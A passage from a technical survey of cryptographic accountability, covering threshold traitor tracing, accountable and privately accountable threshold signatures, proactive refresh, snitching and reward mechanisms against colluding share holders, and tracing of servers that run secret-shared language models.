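Public tracing prevents an accuser from lying about the result of a test, but a dishonest dealer could still plant a decoder. According to Canard's group, two other papers from 2025 let anyone trace and don't need a trusted dealer for the holders' private keys. They are *Traceable Threshold Encryption Without a Trusted Dealer*, by Bormet, Hofmann and Othman, which can identify up to t colluders, and *Silent Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Chakrabarti and colleagues. An accusation based on Bob's key carries much more weight if nobody else has ever had it. Both papers' proofs use the generic group model, which assumes that attackers treat the group as a black box and don't exploit how a computer represents its elements. In ordinary traitor tracing, there is a related problem that the authority that issues the keys can read every message. *Decentralizing Traitor Tracing*,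 by Goyal, Snyder and Yadugiri (2026), deals with this by splitting the authority into several.

A large quantum computer could break the Diffie–Hellman and pairing assumptions. In August 2026, Canard's group presented a lattice scheme at Selected Areas in Cryptography that combines public tracing with security based on the learning-with-errors problem. It works like the group-based scheme, except that the dealer subtracts a secret vector from each share instead of dividing the share by a secret number. The ciphertext contains what a holder needs to cancel that vector. Holders must add a lot of random noise to their partial decryptions to avoid revealing their keys. For now the scheme mainly shows that such a construction is possible, since the noise requires numbers longer than λ bits and each ciphertext encrypts a single bit.

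### Smaller ciphertexts and more names

Another line of work adapts the method of switching off one subscriber's key at a time. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to build the first scheme from standard assumptions in which public keys, holders' keys and ciphertexts all grow only as a power of log n. In earlier schemes without program obfuscation, at least one of these sizes grew with the cube root of n or faster. The paper's main construction uses pairings.

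They also propose a lattice version, in which decryption takes more holders than the number of colluders the scheme is guaranteed to keep the secret from. Suppose the scheme is secure against 40 colluders, and decryption takes 60 holders. Canard and colleagues object that a coalition of 50 may then learn something about the secret without the tracer being able to identify anyone. The secret sharing method behind this version also relies on unproven properties.

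Most of these schemes guarantee that the tracer can identify only one colluder, although at least t must have taken part. Suppose there are five holders and a threshold of 3, and holders 2, 3 and 5 built the decoder. The tracer switches off keys in numerical order. The decoder still works with key 1 off, but stops when key 2 is also off because it has only two usable keys left. The tracer accuses holder 2 but learns nothing from switching off further keys, because the decoder has already failed. If the colluders know the numbering, they can also predict who will be blamed. Holders 3 and 5 could sell without much fear, perhaps paying holder 2 extra for the risk.

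In their 2026 paper on catching many traitors, Boneh and colleagues prove that this is a limitation of all existing tracing techniques unless ciphertexts become large. To name a colluders, a ciphertext has to grow at least in proportion to

(a − 1) / (t − a + 1)

For a threshold of 60, this bound is about 1 for naming half of the colluders, 4.5 for naming 50, and 59 for naming all of them. Naming half is therefore possible in principle without much longer ciphertexts, but naming the last few requires much longer ones. The bound is stronger for schemes based on fingerprinting codes.

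The same paper has a pairing-based scheme that identifies t colluders with ciphertexts of size on the order of t², assuming the underlying problems are exponentially hard. It also describes a new tracing method that identifies nearly t colluders with ciphertexts whose size doesn't depend on t. But its proof relies on ideal obfuscation, which hides everything about a program except its outputs, and which nobody knows how to build.

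The sizes compare as follows, where Q is the number of letters in the code's alphabet:

| Scheme | Ciphertext | Assumption | Notable property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues, 2024 | 2 group elements | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Public key has 3 elements per position |
| Boneh and colleagues, 2024, second version | 4 group elements | Diffie–Hellman variant with pairings | Public key has 3 elements in total |
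| Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025 | 2 or 12 group elements | Pairings | Resists altered ciphertexts |
| Canard and colleagues, 2025 | Q + 1 parts | Groups without pairings | Anyone can trace |
| Das and colleagues, 2025 | Power of log n | Bilinear Diffie–Hellman | All keys are equally small |
| Boneh and colleagues, 2026 | Order of t² | Pairings, exponentially hard | Names t colluders |
| Canard and colleagues, 2026 | Q + 1 parts and a long vector, for one bit | Learning with errors | Anyone can trace, also after quantum computers |

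### Decoders that need the buyer's help

Fewer than t holders can't decrypt alone, but they can sell a decoder that takes the missing partial decryptions as input. Tracing is easy if the decoder works whenever it has enough of them. Suppose there are six holders, the threshold t is 4, and holders 1, 3 and 5 built the decoder. The tracer gives it a partial decryption from holder 1, and it doesn't work. The tracer then adds one from holder 2, and it does. Holder 2 must be innocent, because the decoder didn't already have her share. The same test clears holders 4 and 6, which leaves holders 1, 3 and 5 as the culprits.

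Sellers can prevent this by building a decoder that accepts only the exact number of missing pieces, and none from the sellers. If the pieces show whom they come from, the counting argument about reconstruction boxes with public points applies too, and tracing a large group becomes hopeless. Boneh and colleagues therefore settle for confirmation, in which somebody who already suspects a particular group can prove that it built the decoder. The proof must be designed carefully, because it could otherwise incriminate an innocent holder. In the example, the culprits could publish the partial decryptions of holders 2, 3, 5 and 6 and accuse holders 1 and 4, although holder 4 did nothing. The decoder works with the pieces from 2 and 3, and with those from 5 and 6, exactly as it would if holders 1 and 4 had built it.

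Buyers who are also holders create a further problem. Suppose holders 2 and 3 sell holder 5 a program that becomes a complete decoder once she adds her own key. An investigator who seizes the decoder may trace it to holder 5 alone, leaving the sellers unidentified. *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) shows that existing techniques are inherently vulnerable to such sales. It proposes a scheme that identifies several colluders, because if there is only one buyer, at least one of two identified holders must be a seller. The scheme's ciphertexts still grow more slowly than the number of holders.

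Outsiders can also help a decoder, because many systems publish the holders' partial decryptions during normal operation. Colluders may use them to evade tracing or even to frame an honest holder. *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Partial-Insider Resilience* (Bormet and Othman, 2026) presents a scheme that withstands this and needs no trusted dealer.

### Signatures that name their signers

Accountability is much easier to get for signatures than for decryption. A signature has no effect until somebody verifies it, and the verifier can reject any signature that doesn't show who made it. Decrypting a message in secret leaves nothing comparable to check.

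In Shamir's example of the company cheques, each executive has a share of one signing key, so a forged cheque looks the same whichever three executives signed it. An accountable threshold signature identifies the group that made it. The simplest such scheme, which Bitcoin uses for accounts with several owners, involves no secret sharing. Each of the n holders creates their own key pair, and the joint public key is the list of n public keys. To sign, t holders each make an ordinary signature, and the verifier accepts any message with valid signatures under t of the listed keys. If three of five bank executives approve a fraudulent transfer, their signatures identify them.

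With a threshold of 60 and 64 bytes per signature, the simple scheme takes 3,840 bytes. Any accountable scheme must at least encode which group signed, which takes 94 bits for 60 out of 100 holders. Several other schemes come much closer to this minimum.

Having the holders of an ordinary shared key sign the list of participants along with the message is not enough. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that the signers could put other people's names on the list.

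In the simple scheme there is no joint key to rebuild. Three executives who meet in secret can sign only with their own three keys, so the signature identifies them. If the holders instead have shares of a single ordinary key, the system can require everyone who takes part in signing to identify themselves, but this records only official use. Once t holders have rebuilt the key elsewhere, they can make signatures that carry no names and that every verifier accepts. Even a truly accountable signature shows only whose keys made it, and those keys may have been stolen. It also can't be used to detect that holders have copied or sold their keys until somebody uses them and the owner sees the result.

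### Names that only a tracer can read

An organisation may not want the public to know who approved a payment, or how many machines an attacker would have to break into. Accountable signatures reveal both. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, presented a compromise in 2022. In outline, it works like this:

1. The signers make an accountable signature.
2. They encrypt it so that only the tracer can read it.
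3. They attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces anyone that the encrypted text contains a valid accountable signature on the message, without revealing anything else about it.

The public checks the proof, and the tracer decrypts the signature if something goes wrong. A combiner assembles the signers' contributions and therefore learns who they are. If the combiner's key leaks, the signers' names may become public, but nobody can use the key to forge a signature or frame anyone.

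A general proof of this kind is slow, so Boneh and Komlo also designed two faster schemes based on Schnorr signatures, a common type. For 20 holders, a signature in the simpler scheme contains 24 group elements and 45 numbers, or about 2.2 kilobytes. The other scheme's signatures are about 40 times shorter when there are many holders, but tracing takes longer. A fully traceable signature that hides the threshold needs at least one bit per holder, because any subset of the holders might have signed. The signature can be much shorter if the tracer only has to confirm a suspicion. With 20 holders, a tracer could try all of the roughly one million possible groups.

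Boneh and Komlo give the example of a web server whose signing key is shared among several machines. If a fake server starts using the key, the owner can take the tracing key out of storage and use it with the fake server's signatures to identify the machines the attacker broke into. The accountable parties here are computers, and the owner learns which ones to repair.

### Changing the shares without changing the key

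An attacker who steals one share a week has enough after t weeks. Proactive refresh prevents this by giving all holders new shares of the same secret at regular intervals. With Shamir's scheme, the holders can jointly create a random polynomial whose constant term is 0 and add its values to their shares. In the small example, adding 2X + X² modulo 11 changes the shares at points 1, 2 and 3 from 2, 6 and 7 to 5, 3 and 0, and interpolation still gives the secret, 3·5 − 3·3 + 0 = 6. But an attacker who combines the old share at point 1 with the new ones at points 2 and 3 gets 3·2 − 3·3 + 0 = −3, which is 8 modulo 11 instead of 6.

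Accountable signatures make refreshing keys difficult because each holder's key also identifies them. In the simple scheme, the public list contains one key per holder, so changing a key requires changing the list. According to Boneh and colleagues, companies that keep digital assets for customers therefore create all keys from scratch and register a new public key, which is expensive, so they rarely do it. Boneh and colleagues believe that proactive refresh could have made some well-known thefts harder, including those from the blockchain bridges Ronin and Multichain.

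One solution for large groups uses two levels of keys. All n holders share a permanent key, which they can refresh because it doesn't have to identify anyone. At the start of each period, they create new accountable keys and certify them with the permanent key. A signature then consists of the period's public key, its certificate, and an accountable signature on the message. Every holder has to take part in certifying, so one absent holder can delay the next refresh.

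The paper also has more efficient schemes based on standard signatures, but these protect less well against false accusations. Suppose the threshold is 3 and Anna, Ben and Clara collude. They steal David's key in March and Emil's in April. In the two-level scheme, they can't make a signature that names Anna, David and Emil, because they never had David's and Emil's keys for the same period. The efficient schemes guarantee only that a signature can't name somebody whose key was never stolen, which doesn't protect David or Emil.

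If a thief steals a whole group's keys within one period, no later refresh can undo the theft. The public key stays the same, and a verifier can't tell when a signature was made, so the thief can keep signing in that group's name for as long as the public key is in use.

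## Can colluders be induced to inform on each other when nothing is found?

An investigator starts tracing from something she has obtained, such as a reconstruction box, a pirate decoder or a forged signature. If t holders pool their shares and quietly act on what they learn, she has nothing to start from. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021) describes this weakness in services that keep a message encrypted until a set date. The agents of these services can secretly open selected messages early.

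Even when the owner finds nothing, the colluders know what they did. She can try to ensure that at least one of them ends up with evidence against the others, and then pay for that evidence. This works only if a colluder is willing to betray the rest.

### Evidence that colluders can't avoid seeing

Suppose Alice attaches a random token to her secret before sharing it, and promises a reward to whoever shows the token to a judge before the official opening. Holders who send each other their shares will all see the token. But if they pool their shares through MPC, their protocol can reconstruct the secret and the token internally and output only the secret, so nobody sees the token. Hiding the token better doesn't help, because the colluders know how the scheme works and decide what their protocol outputs.

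Dziembowski and colleagues get around this by making reconstruction too slow to run inside MPC. An ordinary computer can evaluate a hash function millions of times a second, but each hash takes orders of magnitude longer inside MPC because common hash functions have no algebraic structure that a protocol could exploit. Recovering the secret in their scheme, secret sharing with snitching, takes an enormous number of hashes, so the colluders have to let one of them do the hashing on an ordinary machine, and the inputs to those hashes are evidence.

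The security proof distinguishes fast hashes, which one party computes alone, from slow hashes, which several parties compute inside MPC. Colluders can make as many fast hashes as they like, but only a fixed number of slow ones, called their budget, before the official opening.

### A puzzle for two holders

Suppose Alice shares a secret between Anna and Ben so that recovering it takes both of them. With a security parameter of 128, the dealing works as follows:

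1. Anna and Ben each choose 128 random strings of 128 bits. Alice chooses 128 much shorter random strings, which are the answers to 128 puzzles.
2. For each puzzle, the three run a small MPC protocol. It combines Anna's string with Ben's by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree, appends Alice's answer, and hashes the result. The parties learn only the hash.
3. All three send the hashes to the judge, who checks that the lists agree and keeps them.
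4. Alice hashes the first bits of her 128 answers to make a key, encrypts the secret with it, and gives the encrypted secret to both holders.

To open the secret, Anna sends Ben her strings. Ben combines them with his own and tries every possible answer to each puzzle until the hash matches. In a toy version, Anna's string is 1011, Ben's is 0110 and Alice's answer is 101. The combined string is 1101. Ben hashes it with 000, then 001, and so on, and finds the match on his sixth attempt. The first bit of that answer, 1, goes into the key.

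The combined string is the evidence, because Ben can't have it unless Anna gave him her string. He needs it for his first attempt, and if he has it before the official opening, he can inform on her. He passes it to Alice, who adds her answer, and the judge checks the pair with a single hash. Alice can't forge this evidence because she never learns the holders' strings. Even with Ben's help, she can't frame Anna as long as Anna keeps her strings secret.

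Anna and Ben could avoid creating evidence by running the whole search inside MPC. The length of Alice's answers makes this too slow. For a budget of σ slow hashes and a security parameter κ, each answer has

d = ⌈log₂(σ/κ)⌉ + 4

bits. For a budget of 2³⁰, or about a billion, this gives 27 bits. An honest opening then takes about 67 million attempts per puzzle and 8.6 billion in total, eight times the budget. At ten million hashes a second, Ben would need about 14 minutes. The dealing takes only 128 hashes inside MPC, and each holder stores 2 kilobytes of strings.

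If colluders could compute a thousand hashes a second inside MPC, a budget of a billion hashes would take them twelve days. For a secret that must stay closed for a year, Alice would need a budget about thirty times as large, and the honest opening would take seven hours. The scheme therefore suits secrets with an opening date, such as sealed bids and documents under embargo. It offers no protection after the official opening, when the holders have good reason to know the combined strings.

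The scheme uses 128 puzzles because colluders could solve a single one by luck. The budget covers a sixteenth of the possible answers to all the puzzles, so with one puzzle they would have a one in sixteen chance of succeeding without leaving evidence. With 128, they would solve about 16 and have to guess the remaining bits of the key. The proof allows for much better luck, but even with only 32 puzzles unsolved, their chance of guessing all the missing bits would be one in four billion.

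The guarantee also covers partial information. Colluders who only want to know whether a bid exceeds a certain amount still need the key. If they reconstruct one secret in ten, evidence arises about one time in ten.

The scheme depends on hashing inside MPC remaining slow, and Dziembowski's group leave open how well real hash functions satisfy this assumption. It must also hold for trusted execution environments, which are chips that hide a computation even from the machine's owner. If such a chip hashed at close to normal speed, it could do the search and delete the combined strings. Faster MPC would also help colluders, but an owner whose servers compute on their shares needs MPC to be fast.

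### From two holders to many

For a threshold t among n holders, Alice could split a random key with Shamir's scheme and lock each holder's share in a two-person puzzle with every other holder. But each holder would need only one trusted partner to open their share. Once enough holders had done this, they could pool the opened shares, and nobody outside those pairs would have any evidence.

Dziembowski's group therefore split each holder's share a second time, again with threshold t, and lock each piece in a puzzle with a different holder. Fewer than t friends can safely open the puzzles among themselves, but they always need pieces that involve an outsider, who might inform on them. Dealing now takes about κn² hashes inside MPC, which is 12,800 for ten holders and 1.28 million for a hundred. At a thousand hashes a second, dealing to a hundred holders takes 21 minutes.

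The scheme guarantees only that some colluder can inform. If everyone sends their strings to a leader, only the leader has evidence. If ten colluders pick their leader at random, an undercover agent among them has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, and no chance if they always pick the same trusted person. Dziembowski's group compare their informer to a criminal who turns crown witness, so Alice has to make an offer that appeals to whoever becomes the leader.

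### Colluders who insure each other

A leader can give the other colluders a reason to trust him. Suppose Ben is the leader, and Anna will lose a $10,000 deposit if he informs on her. Ben puts $10,000 of his own into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. The contract pays Anna if the judge ever punishes her. Only Ben has the evidence, so she will be punished only if he informs, and he would then lose more than a modest reward would pay him. Anna can therefore send him her strings without worrying that he will inform on her.

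*Strong Secret Sharing with Snitching* (2025), by Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues, deals with colluders who have this kind of help. ATHENE (2025), a German cybersecurity research centre, describes the paper's aim as keeping systems trustworthy even when conspirators coordinate through smart contracts. Self-snitching counters insurance by letting the insured colluder trigger her own punishment. Suppose the judge pays informers $2,000. If Anna can inform on herself under another name, she loses her $10,000 deposit but collects the $2,000 and Ben's insurance. Any insurance above $8,000 would give her a profit at his expense. If he offers less, she still risks a loss.

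Kelkar's group, whose work appears below, object that this model lets colluders use a contract in only one way. Colluders can also threaten informers.

### Evidence from a single decryption

Threshold traitor tracing can't identify colluders who decrypt one message and pass on its contents. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of unavoidable evidence to this case. If t holders decrypt a message without permission, at least one of them learns a proof that they did so, even if they used MPC. The colluders learn that message but not the decryption key, so the scheme has to produce evidence for each decryption separately.

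A commercial operator would then know that a partner could expose it at any time. A single key holder has no partner and could delete the proof. The paper therefore also considers encryption in which decryption succeeds only if the proof becomes public.

### What it costs to make betrayal pay

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) assumes that evidence of collusion is available and examines whether anybody would use it. Suppose ten holders can each gain $1,000 by colluding, but only if all ten take part. Before receiving their shares, they each deposit $1,001. If anyone reports collusion, all ten lose their deposits. The informer receives $1,009 if there is exactly one report, but nobody receives anything if there are two or more. Because reports are anonymous, one colluder could otherwise send several and collect several rewards.

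If all ten keep quiet, any of them can gain another $8 by informing. Once one does, the other nine have each lost $1,001 and gained only $1,000. A holder who expects to be among those nine does better by staying honest, which prevents the collusion because it needs all ten.

This works only if the colluders can't respond. They know the rules in advance, so they can write their own contract that takes a deposit from each of them and destroys all the deposits if anyone informs. A small threat is enough to outweigh a gain of $8. A larger reward doesn't solve the problem, because it has to come out of the holders' deposits. An informer can gain at most the other nine, so the threat of losing nine times a holder's deposit always works. Kelkar's group prove that every reward scheme fails against a large enough threat, even if informers are anonymous and their evidence names every colluder. Anonymity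 doesn't help because the contract can punish everybody.

Likewise, an investigator who traces colluders for money could join their contract and accept a penalty for naming them.

An owner can still make such threats expensive. In the best mechanism Kelkar's group found, each holder deposits the gain from colluding plus an extra amount γ, and if only one holder informs, that holder receives all the deposits. In the example with γ = $1,000, each holder deposits $2,000 and the informer receives $20,000.

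The colluders could deter informing by threatening each member with a penalty of $18,000. But it is cheaper to agree that one of them will inform and share the reward. Each of the other nine has lost $2,000 and gained $1,000, so the informer has to pay them at least $9,000 in total. The informer could keep the whole reward unless the colluders' contract holds a deposit of at least $9,000.

In general, colluders need deposits of about (t − 1)γ each, and no mechanism of this kind can do much better. With 1,000 colluders, an extra deposit of $1,000 forces each to risk about $1 million, but with three colluders, each risks only $2,000. The method is therefore much weaker for a secret shared among a few large companies than for a blockchain with hundreds of validators.

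The deposits also have to grow with the value of the secret. Suppose ten custodians look after a cryptocurrency wallet containing $600,000, and any six can empty it. Each of the six would gain $100,000. If the mechanism also has to repay the wallet's owner, each custodian has to deposit 2t/n times that gain, which is $120,000, plus γ. Before adding γ, the ten deposits total $1.2 million, twice the value of the wallet.

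A wallet at least has a known value. When only the customer knows how much is at stake, Kelkar's group suggest that she state an amount and pay a premium for insurance up to that amount. She has nothing to gain from exaggerating, since any payment to her comes out of the custodians' deposits. But if a shared key signs legal documents, the profit from two conflicting signatures could be almost any amount, and even the customer may not know it. Sudden changes in value cause a similar problem, because the custodians have already made their deposits.

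### Customers as informers

Colluders have a harder time using threats to stop customers from informing on them. When servers share a signing key and must record every request in a public log, a customer who pays for a secret signature gets a valid signature on a message that isn't in the log. That signature proves collusion, and the customer can present the proof in zero knowledge, so the servers can't tell which signature was used as evidence.

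The servers might demand a deposit from the customer as security against informing, but the customer could inform once the servers returned it. The servers would therefore have to keep it for as long as the service runs, which Kelkar's group think no customer would accept. The servers' own deposits can stay locked for that long as a cost of doing business. In this setting, rewards for informers can work however large a deposit the colluders demand, provided that the informers remain anonymous.

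The proof requires a log that reveals something about each request. With blind signatures, where the signers learn nothing about the message, nobody can show that a particular signature is missing from the log. If the log stored a one-way function of each message, customers would again be able to inform, but they would lose some privacy.

Anyone must also be able to verify the result on its own, as they can with a signature. If checking the result requires a separate certificate, dishonest servers can give the customer the result without the certificate. The same problem arises with a secretly shared AI model, whose answers don't show which weights produced them.

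### When the only evidence is the secret

In *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Gong, Kate and colleagues try not to assume anything about how holders collude. Besides MPC, holders might use a cloud service that computes on encrypted data, or a channel nobody has thought of yet. Without an assumption about the method, an informer can show only that they know the secret.

Their first mechanism is a race. The first holder to prove knowledge of the secret before the official opening gets a reward, and every other holder pays a fine. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) had earlier proposed paying informers out of the other participants' deposits. If at least two colluders care about money, both will want to report, and the slower of the two has at most an even chance of winning. The mechanism deters this colluder if

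½(fine + fee − reward) > V

where V is the value of the secret to a colluder and the fee is what each holder earns for honest service. Take a value of $1,000, a fee of $100 and a reward of $500. The fine must then exceed $2,400. With a fine of $2,500, the slower colluder can expect 1,000 + ½·600 − ½·2,500 = $50, which is less than the $100 for staying honest.

A holder might already know the secret, perhaps because they know Alice personally, and could then report a collusion that never happened. Alice therefore also shares a random decoy and deals the shares of the two in random order. A reporter has to say which shares led to the secret, and someone who never reconstructed anything can only guess.

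Alice also knows the secret, so she could frame the other holders by giving it to one holder in return for part of the reward. Kelkar's group leave a similar problem open for people who back up a key with custodians and keep a copy. Gong's group make Alice pay the holders for their service. With seven holders, the other six receive $600 in fees, more than the $500 reward, so she would lose money by framing them. However, honest owners must also pay high fees if they want to offer a generous reward.

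### How the race can punish innocent holders

The race fines everyone except the winner, whether or not they colluded. Gong's group accept this because they expect the fines to prevent collusion. But suppose the threshold is 60 out of 100, and 59 holders are malicious and don't mind losing money. A sixtieth holder can join them, report first and collect the reward. The other 59 colluders and the 40 holders who did nothing all pay the fine.

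Fining only the colluders would require knowing who they are, and in an ordinary threshold scheme any holder could have been the sixtieth colluder. Suppose the same 59 holders collude either with Clara or with David. If neither Clara nor David reports anything, both cases look the same to the judge, who can't fine either person without risking punishing an innocent one. The fine then has to fall on one of the 59. That holder won't report, and the same reasoning applies to the next holder, and so on until nobody reports. Gong's group conclude that, in their model, any effective mechanism for an ordinary threshold scheme risks harming innocent holders.

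The hash puzzles avoid this problem because each combined string contains random strings from particular holders. But they depend on MPC being slow, which Gong's group chose not to assume.

### Groups in which two reporters identify a third

Gong's group instead change who may reconstruct the secret. In a trackable access structure, a few members of an authorised group are enough to identify the rest. Their example has seven holders and seven groups of three:

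{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 6}, {3, 5, 7}

Every pair of holders belongs to exactly one group, so if holders 1 and 4 prove that they know the secret, their missing partner must be holder 5.

Reporting gets more complicated when several groups collude at once. Suppose everyone except holder 2 takes part. If holders 1 and 3 report first, they point to holder 2, the only innocent holder. Gong's group therefore adds rules to deter surplus reports. If there are three or more reports, the judge fines the last reporter who doesn't form a complete group with other reporters. If there is no such reporter, the judge fines whoever reported last.

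Now suppose the six colluders would report in the order 1, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7. Working backwards from the last:

- Holder 7 would complete the group {1, 6, 7}, but would pay the fine as the last reporter, so 7 stays silent.
- Holder 6 now comes last and completes {3, 4, 6}, so 6 stays silent for the same reason.
- Holder 3 then belongs to no complete group, since the other reporters are 1, 4 and 5, and would pay the fine for that.
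- Holder 5 would pay as the last reporter, or as the missing partner of 1 and 4 if they alone report.

Holder 5 loses either way and does better by refusing to collude. The same argument applies to the slowest member of every other group. But the proof assumes that the holders work out this whole sequence in advance and have a good idea of who can report fastest. Companies with good legal advice might work out the sequence, but who can report fastest depends on network delays.

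The design also makes honest reconstruction less reliable. Of the 35 possible groups of three, only seven can recover the secret. If holders 1, 2 and 3 are all absent, the other four cannot recover it, because each of those seven groups includes at least one of the absent holders. An ordinary 3-out-of-7 scheme would still work with any four holders absent.

The mechanism for seven holders deters collusion only if none of them is malicious. A similar design with 13 holders in groups of four tolerates one malicious holder, but four absent holders can block it. Much larger designs can withstand the absence of most holders, but their shares are bigger. In the construction for groups that two reporters can identify, each share can grow to about n times the size of the secret. The seven-holder design is one of the few with shares no larger than the secret.

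### Colluders who trust each other

All these schemes rely on colluders who would betray each other for money. Holders who work together for years have less reason to, because an informer gives up the profits from every later collusion. If a colluder values each round at 90% of the previous one, an endless series is worth ten times the current round. The reward then has to outweigh the equivalent of nine further rounds of profit, as well as the current round's share of the risk.

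Gong's group give a condition for an unknown number of secrets, but it is incompatible with their condition for deterring collusion in a single round. The single-round condition requires the slowest reporter to expect less from colluding and reporting than from staying honest. The condition for an unknown number of secrets requires the same holder to expect more from colluding and reporting than from colluding forever, which has a higher expected payoff than honesty. Their guarantee is therefore convincing only when the number of secrets is known and finite. A reward aimed at the fastest reporter might repair the other case.

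Trust between colluders is also a problem in outsourced computing, where a customer gives the same task to two cloud providers and compares their answers. *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification*, by Wang, Ren and Song, argues that trust built over many rounds makes existing deposit schemes ineffective.

If t holders trust each other completely, or belong to the same organisation, none of them will inform on the others. According to the IACR abstract of the strong snitching paper, the original scheme's guarantee holds only if there is no large coalition of mutually trusting parties. Dziembowski's group exclude from their model a single actor who holds t shares, because that actor already knows the secret.

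To check this, an owner has to find out who controls each holder, because one investor in an open system can register as many participants. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* gives a condition under which collusion between two investors pays only if both have a large stake. Suppose reconstruction takes 60 participants, each with a deposit of $1,000, and the profit from collusion is below $29,000. Two investors will then collude only if each has invested at least $30,000, enough for 30 participants. An investor who controls all 60 doesn't need a partner, so there is no one else whom a reward could induce to inform.

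## Does tracing survive when servers compute on their shares?

In most of the schemes so far, shares stay in storage until someone reconstructs the secret. Servers that run an AI model on secret-shared weights use their shares for every prompt, and every step of the computation gives them new shares that they can leak.

The additive example from the beginning shows the problem. To compute 3·5 + 2 modulo 256, two servers turned 201 and 60, their shares of 5, into 93 and 180, their shares of 17. Suppose each server had also received a secret string that identifies it, as in the traceable scheme from 2021. The strings play no part in this arithmetic, so the servers can withhold them and sell only 93 and 180. The buyer adds the two numbers modulo 256 to get 17, then subtracts 2 and divides by 3 to recover the secret, 5.

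A language model produces such intermediate values in every layer. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) runs language models on three servers, which start each layer with shares of the weights and of the previous layer's output, and end it with shares of the new output. A buyer who collects enough of these shares can read the customer's prompt. The weights are at risk too. If a layer multiplies 4,096 inputs by a table of weights, each token gives the buyer one linear equation for every row of the table. About 4,096 sufficiently different tokens would determine all the weights in that layer, apart from rounding errors.

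### Why marked shares don't fit ordinary MPC

Goyal and colleagues address this question in the second half of their 2021 paper. A client wants n servers to carry out a large computation on a private input. She knows the computation in advance and can spend a long time preparing for it, but once she has the input, her work must depend only on the lengths of the input and output. The servers may sell a collector anything they see during the protocol, and the client wants to trace at least one seller.

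If she uses the traceable scheme to share her input, the servers can't run a standard MPC protocol on it, because standard protocols need linear shares, where adding shares of two values gives shares of their sum. In the traceable scheme, a bit is the inner product of the holder's string L and a mask R, and adding these shares doesn't always give shares of the sum. With strings of one bit, L = 1 and R = 0 stand for the bit 0, and so do L = 0 and R = 1. Adding the two pairs gives L = 1 and R = 1, which stand for 1, although 0 + 0 is 0.

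At every step, the servers could instead run a small MPC protocol that rebuilds the inputs, computes the result and deals new traceable shares of it. But they could then sell what they see inside this protocol, so it would have to be traceable too, which is the problem the client started with.

### A masked table for every gate

Goyal's group share the computation instead of the input. They write the computation as a circuit of gates, such as AND, that each take two bits and output one. The client picks a random mask bit for every wire and prepares a table for every gate. Each table lists the gate's masked output for the four possible pairs of masked inputs.

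Take an AND gate whose input wires have the masks 1 and 0 and whose output wire has the mask 1. A mask of 1 flips the bit and a mask of 0 leaves it alone:

| Masked inputs | Real inputs | Real output | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

The client deals traceable shares of all four entries before she knows her input. If the input turns out to be 1 and 1, she sends the servers the masked bits 0 and 1. They reconstruct the second entry, which is 0, and return it. She flips it and gets the correct answer, 1. In a larger circuit, the servers use each gate's masked output to pick an entry in the next gate's table, and they never see an unmasked bit.

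When the servers reconstruct an entry, they must not broadcast the strings L, which are the evidence in this scheme. If they did, a dishonest client with one accomplice among the servers could collect the strings and frame the other servers. Instead, the servers exchange their shares of the masks R and rebuild the masks. Each server then computes the inner products locally and broadcasts only the resulting Shamir share.

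### Changing one entry at a time

In the example, the servers open one entry and leave three closed. The opened entry reveals nothing about the client's input because a random bit masks it. Any information a reconstruction box gets about the input must therefore come from the closed entries, which the servers' submissions can reveal if at least t servers sell.

To find a seller, the tracer overwrites the closed entries one by one with the value of the opened entry. In the example, it changes the first 1 to a 0, then the second and the third, and tests the box after each change. Once all four entries are 0, nothing the servers hold depends on the input. The tracer then makes the same kind of changes in reverse until it reaches the table for a different input. A box that can tell the two inputs apart must behave differently after at least one of these changes.

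Any two neighbouring steps differ only in one bit that the client shared, which reduces the problem to tracing stored shares. The tracer fixes everything else and runs the 2021 storage tracer on that bit to extract a seller's string L.

For a circuit with |C| gates, it takes up to 4|C| changes to reach tables that don't depend on the input, and up to 4|C| more to get back. If the box's chance of giving a particular answer differs by ε between the two inputs, at least one change shifts that chance by ε/(8|C|) or more. The same averaging argument applies to pirate decoders, but here the number of changes grows with the size of the computation.

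### The guarantee for a language model

Goyal and colleagues prove that the chance of tracing a seller is at least on the order of

(nε/(n − t + 1)) / (|C| + (n − 1)ε/(n − t + 1))

With five servers, a threshold of 4 and a perfect box, this is 2.5/(|C| + 2), up to a constant factor. Using the constants from the conference version of the proof, it is about 0.16/|C|. With the same servers and box, the guaranteed chance would be about 62% for shares in storage, compared with about one in 6,400 for a computation with a thousand gates.

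A language model with seven billion weights carries out about seven billion multiplications to produce a token. With 8-bit numbers, a simple multiplication circuit has 64 AND gates and 56 one-bit adders, and adding the product to a 32-bit running total takes 32 more adders. At five gates per adder, this makes about 500 gates for each weight, or roughly 3.5 trillion for each token, not counting the rest of the model. The guaranteed chance of tracing a seller is then about one in 22 trillion.

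This figure is a proved minimum, and sellers don't necessarily know how to build a box that brings the chance anywhere near it. Goyal's group don't describe one. The proof has to cover a box whose reaction is spread evenly over trillions of table entries. If a box got all its information from a few entries, its reaction would be concentrated in a few steps, and tracing could work nearly as well as it does for storage. But an owner can't rely on sellers to build that kind of box, and the evenly spread kind would also be infeasible to test, because a tracer would need on the order of 10²⁷ queries to notice that an answer has become more frequent by one part in 28 trillion.

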